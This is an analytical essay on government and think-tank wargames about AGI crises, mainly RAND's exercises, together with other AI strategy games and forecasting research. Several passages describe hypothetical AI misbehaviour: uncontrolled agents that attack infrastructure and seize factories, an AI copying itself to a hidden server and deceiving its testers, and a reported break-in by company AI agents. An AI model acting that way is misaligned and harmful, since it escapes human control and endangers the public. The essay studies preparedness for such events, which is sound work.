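RAND's researchers expect Washington to make much of its AGI policy in response to crises. They doubt that the government will rely mainly on policies adopted in advance, because AGI could have very large effects and nobody knows what form they will take. Officials can still rehearse a crisis and write plans for it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, give this as the reason for a series of exercises that adapts the Day After method RAND once used for nuclear proliferation and cyberattack. The series is named after the platform on which RAND runs the exercises, and several of its reports share the main title *Infinite Potential*.

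The exercises are part of a larger programme, which, according to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, began in December 2023 with the question of how the US government should respond if AGI emerges.

Earlier exercises give this reasoning some support. After real attacks, the Clinton and Bush administrations acted on existing proposals about cyberattack and smallpox, respectively. But a plan written in advance has to fit the crisis that comes, and Britain's influenza plans did not. The range of possible crises is much wider with AGI than with a disease.

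### Two hours and two turns

An exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation from the players. RAND kept the exercises short so that it could repeat each scenario with many groups. Ten to sixteen players usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the department and agency heads who work out advice for the president. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

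In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on a crisis and answers questions. The players then discuss their objectives and the courses of action that their imaginary staffs have prepared. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. Their advice in the first turn does not affect what happens in the second, so this is still a scripted tabletop exercise.

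The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players are to assume that technology, politics and the country's weaknesses are much as they are today, except where the scenario changes them. This leaves less to explain, which matters because an exercise lasts only two hours. It also limits what players can learn about AGI, because AGI would probably not arrive in a world that was otherwise the same as today's.

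RAND has made the third step of the 1990s version, the return to "the day before", optional. The facilitator always ends by asking the players to reconsider their first advice, but only some groups go on to backcasting. Notetakers record key issues (the judgments on which the players' advice depended), capabilities the players wished the government had, and playbooks they thought somebody should have written. RAND analysts who watched the exercise later review the notes and compare runs of the same scenario.

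The notetakers also record needs that a discussion only implies. This leaves more to the analysts' judgment than the old format did, when every group debated preventive policies itself. For example, if players ask during a crisis whether they can switch off certain machines, an analyst may conclude that the government needs a list of those machines, agreements with their manufacturers and built-in off switches. The players may never have considered whether these measures would be worth the cost.

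By autumn 2025, RAND had run the exercise 52 times with nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, one of the researchers behind the series. By his count, players had spent more than 1,400 hours combined, which works out to about 13 people per session. He described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

### Robot Insurgency

In the scenario called Robot Insurgency, somebody has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to advise the president on how to respond and prevent another attack. Their options include military action against suspected states and shutting down digital systems.

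A week later in the scenario, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and started to take over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time.

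| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Thirty-three of the 50 players were analysts. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people who had worked in government, and three quarters of the third group were junior analysts. The officials came from the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, and the former officials included deputy secretaries. RAND first invited people whose offices dealt with AI policy, then people from other national security agencies, people recommended by those it had invited, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Officials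 who consider the subject far-fetched were therefore less likely to take part, although they would also advise a president in a real crisis.

All four groups argued about who had carried out the attack, because the answer determined what they wanted to do. If it was China, players regarded it as an act of war and wanted a strong response that would also forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

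The first and third of these policies conflict, because it would be very hard for the government to mobilise against China in the western Pacific while asking Beijing to cooperate closely on network security. If Washington wrongly blamed China, two nuclear powers might go to war while the AI continued to spread. If Washington wrongly blamed a rogue AI, it might share information about its defences with the government that was attacking them.

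Smith and colleagues therefore emphasize attribution in their findings and report that players in every run suggested investing in faster ways to trace AI attacks. That suggestion alone is weak evidence, because the script withheld the culprit's identity, as in 1995. The conflict between the responses is stronger evidence, because people who didn't take part can follow the reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, so working out whether an AI agent is acting for a government is no longer a purely hypothetical task.

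Players also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Strengthening defences is the most convincing of these, because isolating a data centre cuts off everyone who depends on it, and the players said they did not know how much economic and social damage their emergency measures would do.

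### Off switches and telephones

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and cut off vulnerable infrastructure, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to take them offline. They used the Department of Homeland Security's categories of critical infrastructure because they had no better list.

Some players proposed physical off switches, since an attacker who controls a robot's software could disable a software switch. While backcasting, two of the groups discussed how putting such switches in large numbers of products would affect security and civil rights. They also wondered how the government could work with so many manufacturers, some of them abroad. These doubts are a good argument for keeping the third step, because an off switch looks obviously necessary during a crisis, but people planning for one beforehand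 must consider who else could use it.

All four groups recommended close coordination with companies, allies and civil society. Only one apparently noticed that a rogue AI of this kind would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications, which would make coordination difficult because nobody could trust a phone call. Even officials with no view on whether AI will go rogue can investigate this problem by asking how they would reach the people in their plans during a large cyberattack.

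Two groups discussed whether civilians should help. Some players thought they might have to, even by destroying robots that could become dangerous. Others objected that people would wreck machines the country needed to recover. The groups did not settle the question, but they agreed that the government would need a plan for communicating with the public.

Players in all four runs also wanted to attack the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wanted rules of engagement for such an opponent, and experts who could work out its goals. But nobody played the AI, so the groups didn't find out whether their plans would have worked.

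Many players thought an effective response might be "nearly impossible", as Smith and colleagues put it, if a rogue AI had already spread as widely as the second turn described. They thought work done beforehand would help most, such as setting up backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing. RAND starts from the premise that the government makes policy mainly in response to crises, but a government that works this way will not have built the backups when it needs them. The players' conclusion therefore supports the early policymaking that RAND considers unlikely, and writing a playbook is only a partial substitute.

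### Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and Societal Warfare

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first published report in the series, covers six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario without an attack. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company tells the US government that its system has passed a performance threshold that the company regards as AGI, and asks for direct support.

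Players first had to decide whether to believe these claims. A twelve-month deadline means little unless somebody can judge whether it is feasible, and the company had an interest in claiming success. Players then disagreed about what the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that could make relations with China less stable in a crisis.

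Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI as a threat to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or slowing down China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. To help American companies, players often suggested more investment and looser energy regulations, and some thought the companies could have access to sensitive or even classified data.

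Under the rules of Intelligence Rising, a large enough lead wins the game. Two Moonshots leaves that question open, so RAND's players had to argue about whether such a lead would last. Their arguments show which beliefs separate people who want to race from those who want to negotiate. Predd and colleagues could not learn from this which side was right, but officials can use the exercise to ask an adviser who recommends a race what exactly China could do with AGI in the first year that the United States could not undo later.

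*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of Viral Uplift, with 119 participants. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI system helped to design, and it causes a pandemic. Several governments and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and about the point at which an attack or a weapons programme should lead to retaliation.

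Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is sensible advice, but it has little to do with AI, because a health service needs to detect a new virus quickly wherever it came from, as COVID-19 had already shown. The choice between restricting models and pursuing particular groups is more specific to the scenario. If AI lets many more people design a virus, keeping track of them all becomes harder, which strengthens the case for controlling the models.

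In the Societal Warfare scenario, China runs an online influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about losing jobs to AI and their fears about its safety. The campaign leads to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on this scenario covers seven games between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. They struggled to separate genuine protest from foreign influence in time to respond. They thought state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear information from Washington.

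According to the report, players found that hostile messages succeed because their recipients already distrust the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. This may be true, but the exercise cannot support it, because the script made the campaign succeed and no one played the people it was aimed at. Players could offer an opinion about why such a campaign might work, but a survey or an experiment would test that opinion much better. The scenario also carries a risk, because officials who practise treating anger about AI as a Chinese operation could become too quick to see one behind an ordinary protest.

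### The syntheses of 2026

RAND has also combined results from several scenarios. Three of these syntheses cover overlapping periods.

| Synthesis | Games | Dates of the games | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and other disruption | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society, Cyber Surprise, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, Remote Control |
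| Economic disruption | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis, Business and Civil Society |
| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Games held in Europe or with European scenarios |

Both syntheses of 26 games include Business and Civil Society, and some of the 17 European games may also appear in the first synthesis. Adding up the counts could therefore include the same game two or three times. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which runs the series, claims "hundreds" of simulations in total on its web page.

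In the first of the three, RAND asks what governments and other institutions would need during a period when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might collapse. Its five scenarios include Cyber Surprise but not Robot Insurgency, the scenario most directly about losing control of AI. Each game in the series is set in a future where AGI advances faster than governance, so players who conclude that governments cannot keep up are partly repeating the premise. The useful results are the more specific ones about which powers or information a government would lack.

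The synthesis on economic disruption covers games whose players came from government, business, civil society and research institutes in the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than unemployment insurance and retraining could respond. They also worried that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist regulation. They could not resolve how quickly to adopt AI, because moving fast could worsen unrest at home and moving slowly could mean falling behind China.

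Simple arithmetic supports their point about taxes. Suppose wages make up 60 percent of a national income of 100, and the government taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 10 percent. It collects 22. If AI raises national income to 120 while the share of wages falls to 40 percent, it collects 21.6. Revenue has fallen slightly even though the economy has grown by a fifth, just as more people need support. A government could tax profits more heavily, but companies might then move abroad, which is why RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the economic games recommends international coordination on AI taxes.

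The report also recommends monitoring the labour market continuously and preparing emergency spending that would start automatically once job losses passed a set level. It suggests piloting shorter working weeks, a universal basic income and national service. A two-hour discussion could not test these proposals, and the pilots would provide much better evidence about a basic income than the games did.

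RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from the economic games, and people then checked the result for accuracy and completeness. This is practical for 26 sessions, but a summary of common themes can easily lose remarks that only one group made, such as the warning about telecommunications in Robot Insurgency, and these may be more valuable than the themes.

### What recurs across the scenarios

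The most consistent demand is for the government to understand AI systems without depending on the companies that build them. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to analyse the rogue agents quickly but pointed out that most experts work in the private sector. In Two Moonshots, players could not check the company's claim to have built AGI. The reports on the economic and Societal Warfare games also recommend that officials be able to examine advanced AI for themselves.

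Players also kept asking for an established way to work with AI companies, whether to shut down robots, share data or intervene in an emergency. China also came up repeatedly, usually as both a rival and a necessary partner. In Robot Insurgency, players wanted both ways to deter China from taking advantage of the crisis and a private channel to ask for its help.

Other demands were specific to particular scenarios: off switches for robots in Robot Insurgency, early warning of disease in Viral Uplift, and automatic emergency spending in the economic games. Attribution mattered in more than one scenario but not in all of them. It dominated Robot Insurgency and was a serious problem in Societal Warfare, but in Two Moonshots everyone knew who was spending the $200 billion. An official with a limited budget should probably begin with the demands that recur across scenarios, because meeting them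 would help in more than one kind of crisis.

The recurring demand for independent expertise is weaker evidence than the number of games suggests, because the same centre designed these scenarios, and in several of them a company or an unknown attacker knows more about the AI than the government does. RAND analyst Gregory Smith co-wrote the Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift, Societal Warfare and economic reports. But there is also evidence outside the games, since anyone can compare how many people at AI companies and in government can evaluate an advanced model.

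### Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France

Other researchers used the method in 2026 with senior officials from three European governments. RAND Europe developed these exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet.

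The crisis involved FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had public money and political support. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers.

This change between the turns was clever because officials could no longer rely on their influence over FlowGPT's developer, as the players had probably been counting on doing, and had to find another policy. A government can threaten to withdraw money from the developer or press it to block suspicious customers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, the second turn mainly reveals who the attacker is.

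Officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They concluded that governments should agree beforehand on what would count as one. They also found it hard to act against a company their government had promoted, since that would mean admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. Nobody had a reliable way to measure the model's risks, so the officials depended on what the developer chose to tell them. They suggested that governments could use public funding and purchasing contracts to get more information.

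Players also preferred giving practical advice to the organisations most exposed to attack over issuing broad public warnings or staying silent. They debated whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help once the crisis had begun, so players wanted agreements that governments could activate quickly.

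People with different jobs in different countries therefore made the same complaint as the American players about depending on AI companies. The script again made the players dependent on these companies, but they were senior officials who would be involved in a real crisis, so their reactions carry more weight than those of the junior analysts in Robot Insurgency. The scenario was also closer to their current work, since it required neither AGI nor an AI acting on its own. RAND's separate synthesis of 17 European games is meant for a broader audience, including company leaders and civil organisations.

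### Tsunami

In Tsunami, RAND's game about relations between states, players act as national leaders who are developing AGI or introducing it into their societies. They also have to deal with economic, military and cultural problems. RAND published an account of the game in October 2025, a few days after the Two Moonshots report.

The players in Two Moonshots all advise the same American president, and China's programme goes ahead whatever they recommend. So they can explore what Washington would want to know about the programme, but not how Beijing would react to an offer or a threat. A game between states can include that reaction, but its runs are harder to compare.

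As in Intelligence Rising, a Chinese concession may reflect only what Western players expect of Beijing. The result would be stronger evidence if Chinese specialists, or people who had worked with Chinese officials, made the same decision in separate runs.

### Funding and stated limits

RAND started the series on its own initiative, without a government client. It paid for the Robot Insurgency research from its own income and from gifts by donors including Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. The only funding RAND lists for the Societal Warfare and economic reports is its own resources, including unrestricted gifts and money from its investment fund.

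Several of the named donors also support work on catastrophic risks from AI. Their money could affect the series without any interference in a report, because it makes studying such risks possible. Readers therefore have much more reason to be cautious about the choice of scenarios than about what the notetakers wrote down. The Air Force had a more direct role in the nuclear exercises it paid for in the 1990s.

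Smith and colleagues describe AGI as hypothetical, call the report an "initial view", and say that their list of capabilities includes only what came up in the four runs. They also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action as they went along, so the groups did not face exactly the same crisis. They want to look for trends across many more runs before judging which policies are best.

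The researchers also propose a test that the 1990s exercises lacked. In future runs, they could let players trace the cyberattack quickly or give them better-protected infrastructure, and see whether this helps. If players with fast attribution still disagreed about whether to mobilise against China, the government would know that better forensics alone would not settle the argument. The test would work best if RAND randomly assigned players to games with or without these advantages, since former deputy secretaries and junior analysts might respond differently to the same information. Other groups could criticise a finished playbook.

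## What the AI games share with the earlier ones and where they differ

This table compares the main games described so far.

| Game | Purpose | Players | Opponent | Form | Runs | Source of technical assumptions | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's political game, 1955–56 | Try out American strategies | RAND analysts, US diplomats | Soviet team of Americans | Free play | 4 | Specialists on call | Method public from 1959 |
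| SIGMA, 1962–67 | Test policy in Southeast Asia | Senior officials and their staffs | Communist teams of Americans | Free play | 10 | Control team's judgment | Secret at the time |
| Proud Prophet, 1983 | Test nuclear strategy | Commanders, defence secretary | Soviet team | Free play | 1 | American war plans | Secret; report heavily redacted |
| Day After, nuclear, early 1990s | Find schools of thought in Washington | Officials, analysts | None | Script | Several per scenario | RAND's designers | Public report |
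| Day After, cyber, 1995 | Define the threat, involve industry | Officials, executives | None | Script | 7 sessions | List of threats, tested on experts | Public report |
| Dark Winter, 2001 | Put officials through a biological attack | Former officials, a governor | None | Script | 1 | Past smallpox outbreaks | Public script |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Test British plans | Officials, health services | None | Script | 1 | Influenza planning | Unpublished until 2020 |
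| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Test American plans | Federal, state and hospital staff | None | Script | 1 main exercise | Influenza projections | Internal until a leak in 2020 |
| Clade X, 2018, and Event 201, 2019 | Promote preparedness | Former officials, business leaders | None | Script | 1 each; Clade X later replayed | Disease models with invented inputs | Public |
| Intelligence Rising, since 2017 | Teach, explore AI futures | Students, researchers, company staff | Rival teams | Free play with fixed rules | 43 in the main study | Designers' technology tree | Public findings |
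| AI Futures Project's exercise | Inform a forecast, teach | Experts, policymakers | A player as the AI, rival governments | Free play | About 25 before *AI 2027* | The group's own forecast | No public list of games |
| RAND's AGI exercises, 2025–26 | Find gaps in preparedness | Officials, analysts | None | Script | 52 by autumn 2025 | RAND's scenario writers | Public reports |

Organisers of AGI games use both of the older forms. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise resemble the political game of the 1950s, with opposing teams and someone who rules on their moves, while RAND's AGI exercises follow its Day After series. The AI games are much shorter. The fourth run of the political game took more than a person-year (roughly 2,000 hours) of work, while players in all 52 of RAND's AGI exercises had spent about 1,400 hours in total by autumn 2025. Short exercises can reach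 many more groups, but they leave little time for the long arguments over open questions that Goldhamer expected to be very useful.

### What the referees know

A referee has to decide both what a weapon or a virus would do and how governments would respond. Nobody has ever had good data on the responses, but designers of nuclear games could draw on weapons tests for the physical effects, and designers of epidemic games on records of past outbreaks.

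This knowledge had gaps. In late 1983, a few months after Proud Prophet, scientists published calculations that smoke from burning cities could cool much of the planet, which would greatly increase the deaths from a nuclear war. Dark Winter's designers chose a rate of infection well above most published estimates. But their critics could identify that figure and cite real outbreaks to argue for a lower one.

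Critics of an AGI game have much less evidence to check it against. Its designers must make assumptions about how fast AI will improve, what a system at each level could do, and how much power it would give its owner. New evidence about the speed of progress appears every month, so people can at least check that assumption. But there is hardly any evidence on whether a country with a short lead in AGI could dominate the others permanently, and what the designers assume about this probably affects the players' behaviour most.

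Designers of AI games have had to change what they count. In 2019 the team behind Intelligence Rising saw that talented researchers wanted to join DeepMind because other talented researchers already worked there, so it built the game around competition for talent. By 2024 Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered computing power a dominant factor, and they created a separate mechanism for it after a player asked for one. Designers of nuclear games had a more stable subject, and in 1983 they were still counting warheads, delivery systems and expected deaths, much as they had in 1955.

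Some assumptions in the AI games are easy to check. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that their games had TSMC's planned factories in Arizona producing chips by 2026 or 2027, but the expected date had slipped to 2028. They add that these factories would make far fewer chips than TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A Chinese seizure of the Taiwanese factories could therefore hurt Western companies more than it did in the games.

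Most rulings depend on what the facilitator knows. RAND's political game had specialists on call. The three people who ran Intelligence Rising trained in the history and philosophy of science, computer science and management information systems, but they had to rule on blockades, treaties and business strategy as well as AI research. They say doing so in real time can be challenging.

Larger wargames often have a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to adjudicate. A white cell that included a chip engineer and a China specialist would make better rulings about Taiwan, but its members would know no more than anyone else about what AGI could do.

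### Playing a mind more capable than one's own

Someone who plays a president badly can be replaced by a better player, but no human player can match a superintelligent AI, because anyone who could think of all its best plans would have to be as capable as the AI. Designers have dealt with this by giving the role to a human anyway, by reducing AI to a technology tree, or by scripting its actions.

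In the AI Futures Project's game, a human plays the AI, which limits what the result can show. If an ordinary person in that role can outwit a room full of experts, a more capable AI presumably could too. But if the player fails, the experts have learned only that they can beat that player.

When the player acting as the AI announces that it has copied itself to a hidden server, the facilitator decides whether it succeeded, whereas in chess the rules determine whether a move works. A victory won that way mostly reflects the facilitator's opinion of what a superintelligence can do. Persuasion is an exception, because a player who turns two governments against each other has to convince the real people playing them. But those people know they are in a game and have little to lose by believing a lie, so even their reactions are an uncertain guide to how persuasive a superintelligence would be.

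A human player also makes the AI seem more familiar than a real one might be. Dice may determine the AI's basic values, but the player fills in the rest from human motives. One person can't act as thousands of copies of an AI working at once.

Organisers could at least give that player some advantages. They could assign the AI to a whole team, show the team the other players' secret orders, or let it take back a failed move, much as RAND's referees could return to an earlier date. This would show how the others cope with an opponent who always knows more than they do, though it would not imitate a superior mind. A language model could also play the role, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that designers of some recent wargames have begun to use AI. Players would then face some of the behaviour of a real AI system, though not one more capable than existing systems.

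In Intelligence Rising, AI is equipment that makes no decisions of its own. So nobody has to imitate a superior mind, but the players also never face an AI that deceives its testers or offers one team a deal against another, and they get no practice at containing a dangerous AI.

The technology tree leads to a dice roll for safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that when teams raced, or made a hasty agreement near the end, humanity's survival almost always depended on a dice roll, "something that we should all find unacceptable". The facilitator typically rolls even when nobody has tried to cheat and the teams have agreed to slow down until they are highly confident that the system is safe. The designers wrote the roll into the rules to represent how hard safety and global governance are, so those players did not choose to gamble. Someone who thinks careful research could make an AI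 reliably safe would want a different rule.

RAND's Robot Insurgency follows a script, so its AI cannot react to a countermeasure, and it never communicates. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control because people often describe the potential harm as very large. They acknowledge that it is unclear how such a loss would happen, but they had to pick one way to write the scenario.

Players in all four runs wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. They said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. A live opponent could have exploited that, for instance by threatening an attack it could not carry out. Players also wanted a psychological analysis of the AI so that they could communicate with it, but the scenario gave it no known motives and had nobody to reply on its behalf.

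A scripted exercise is probably the best of these methods for a government that wants to find gaps in its own plans, because a gap such as the lack of a secure telephone line exists whatever the AI's goals are. Testing whether people could stop a hostile AI calls for a game with a live opponent, though the results of such a game depend on the facilitator's guesses more than those of the other methods do.

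### Companies as players

The Cold War games had no company teams. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and decided when to use them, so the firms that built them had no moves of their own. This began to change before the AI games. In RAND's 1995 exercise, the imaginary attackers broke into networks that mostly belonged to private companies, and chief executives took part, though they played presidential advisers. Event 201 had business leaders on its emergency board.

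In Intelligence Rising, two of the four teams are companies. The referee has to follow six relationships between teams, compared with one in a game between two governments. The American company may lobby the Chinese government as well as its own, and the American government can pay the company, regulate it or try to take it over. Arms control between Washington and Moscow offers little guidance on disputes between a government and a company that is bound by its laws.

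Teams playing the US government seldom tried to use the Defense Production Act, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe as effectively letting federal agencies take control of a firm critical to national security. They suggest this was because the companies had by then gained too much economic power and influence. The game's scoring encourages this outcome, because successful AI products can add to a company's budget and soft power. A real AI company that put many people out of work might become both rich and unpopular, and Congress might then be more willing to act against it.

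The designers also tried other teams in early free-form games, but those that neither did advanced AI research nor had direct power to regulate it found little to do and rarely changed the outcome much. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a game about who builds transformative AI first. Such groups matter more in an emergency. Smith and colleagues point out that the government would depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for information about the rogue AI. No player in Robot Insurgency represents those companies, so nobody can refuse the president's request. A real power company might not want to disconnect its customers because of an unconfirmed intelligence report.

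### Who runs the games

Most of the Cold War games were official and secret, although RAND published its method. Most published AGI games come from non-profits, and donors who worry about AI risk pay for at least part of this work.

A government may leave out of its games the options it does not want to consider, such as withdrawal from Vietnam in the SIGMA games. Similarly, organisers who worry about catastrophe have less reason to run games in which AI progress stalls or the alarm turns out to be false. When organisers publish their scenarios, outsiders can notice what is missing. But officials may speak more freely in a secret game, and the organisers can use real war plans, as they did in Proud Prophet.

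Governments have begun to sponsor some of the public work. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, CIGI's report on the exercise, recommends that governments immediately assess the most challenging scenarios, but describes its findings as preliminary. The UK's AI Security Institute helped develop the exercises for European officials in 2026.

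American agencies have published accounts of exercises on more immediate problems. On 13 June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) simulated a cyberattack involving an important AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that more than 50 experts from governments and companies met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir also took part. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, said the exercise had helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact after an AI incident. The result was modest, but players in RAND's AGI exercises repeatedly asked for this kind of arrangement.

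CISA then tested a draft playbook in a second exercise with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, according to *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. This let the people who would have to follow the plan object to it before an emergency. CISA did not disclose the simulated incident when it held the first exercise, but it now offers scenarios from the series on its website.

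On 27 April 2026, the US Army held a cyber defence exercise at the Pentagon with senior cybersecurity executives from 14 technology companies. In the scenario, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027 has led to cyberattacks on Army networks, and the enemy's AI adapts faster than human defenders can respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* calls this a wargame but describes a seminar, in which each executive suggested how to handle the conflict and officers and officials then asked questions.

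Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, left the exercise with a list of 19 points, none of which was a product. The main one was that the Army must decide how much risk to accept from AI agents that act without human approval. His staff began to work out when the agents might be allowed more freedom, for example during a war. The Army also planned to give two cyber defence units some of the AI tools that came up in the exercise. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) gives a target of 30 to 90 days for trying out promising tools.

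The question about risk is a good one, but the exercise is poor evidence that AI agents need more autonomy. Its premise was that humans were too slow, and its purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI agents. Many of the executives giving advice worked for companies that sell AI or cyber defences. An opposing team might have tried to trick the Army's agents into shutting down a healthy network, which would have given the officers a reason for caution.

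AI companies also prepare for disasters in private. Axios reported in October 2026 that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were working through the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios but said it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable (NDTV, *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*). Anthropic declined to comment, according to *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of the Axios story.

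The spokesperson did not describe the rules or say whether anyone plays an opponent, so these may be discussions rather than games. Axios reports that the companies' planning concentrates on educating members of Congress. Executives do not expect regulation to pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. Like RAND's researchers, they expect a crisis to drive policy. RAND publishes its proposals, so opponents can criticise them before a crisis, whereas a company's private plan may reach Congress only during an emergency, when members have little time to ask who benefits from it.

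### Americans as Soviets, Westerners as Chinese

Having outsiders play the rival government also weakens both AI games and the Cold War games. At RAND in 1956, Americans played the Soviet side and refereed, and an aide to President Johnson's national security adviser sat on the Chinese team in SIGMA I-64. RAND at least chose players who had spent time in the country they represented, whereas players in Intelligence Rising mostly come from the group that requested the game.

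Of the 35 games in the main study that had a physical location, only one was in Asia, in Singapore. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited groups by word of mouth, and acknowledge that players therefore came mainly from circles already interested in AI strategy and risk. They also report that races more often led to negotiations when players portrayed Chinese and American leaders "more realistically". But the facilitators decided what was realistic, and they view the Chinese government from outside, much as their players do.

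The games may exaggerate the danger of a war over AI if China's leaders are less eager to race than Western players assume, or understate it if those leaders would seize Taiwan's chip factories sooner than the players do. Running another 43 games with similar people would not show which is true, because those players would probably make the same assumptions.

Using a script instead of a player for China avoids bad acting but leaves nobody to speak for China's interests. The attacks in Robot Insurgency strike around the world, so Chinese leaders might well suspect Washington and would have reason to treat an American request to lock down their networks as a trick. A player assigned to defend China would probably have raised this within minutes.

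Chinese participants would only partly solve the problem. A serving official might defend his government's public position or use the game to send Washington a message. A Chinese academic may know little about how the leadership would decide in secret, just as few American professors could predict what a president would do in the first hour of a cyberattack. Either would still be better than a Western team at recognising a move that no Chinese government would make.

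## How far the results of a game can be trusted

Nobody can check most crisis games against real outcomes, because the crises in them never happen. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then at Victoria University of Wellington, avoided this problem by disguising real disputes that had already ended and asking people who did not know the outcome to work out what the parties had decided.

### Green's experiments

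Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of forecasting decisions in six disputes, combining his own results with earlier ones. In the first, people with no special knowledge read a description and picked the likeliest decision from a list. In the second, 21 of the 558 game theorists Green had written to did the same. In the third, groups made up mostly of students took one role each and acted out the dispute until they reached a decision or ran out of time.

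One dispute was over nurses' pay in New Zealand. In each group, two players represented management, two represented the union, and a fifth was a mediator whom both sides had to accept if they were still deadlocked after 30 minutes. Eighteen of the 22 groups chose the settlement that the real parties had reached. Two of the groups were made up of experienced people, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. Neither had agreed on anything after an hour and a half, although both picked the real settlement when Green asked them how the dispute would have ended.

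Across the six disputes, role-play gave the right answer 64 percent of the time, the game theorists 37 percent and unaided judgment 28 percent. Picking at random would have scored 27 percent.

Some commentators suspected that Green had chosen disputes that did not suit game theory. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three disputes of the kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast. It also dropped one of the original six, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about a disputed product and nobody played the consumers. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the remaining eight.

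| Dispute | Chance | Novices' judgment | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Pay of American football players | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover bid for a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
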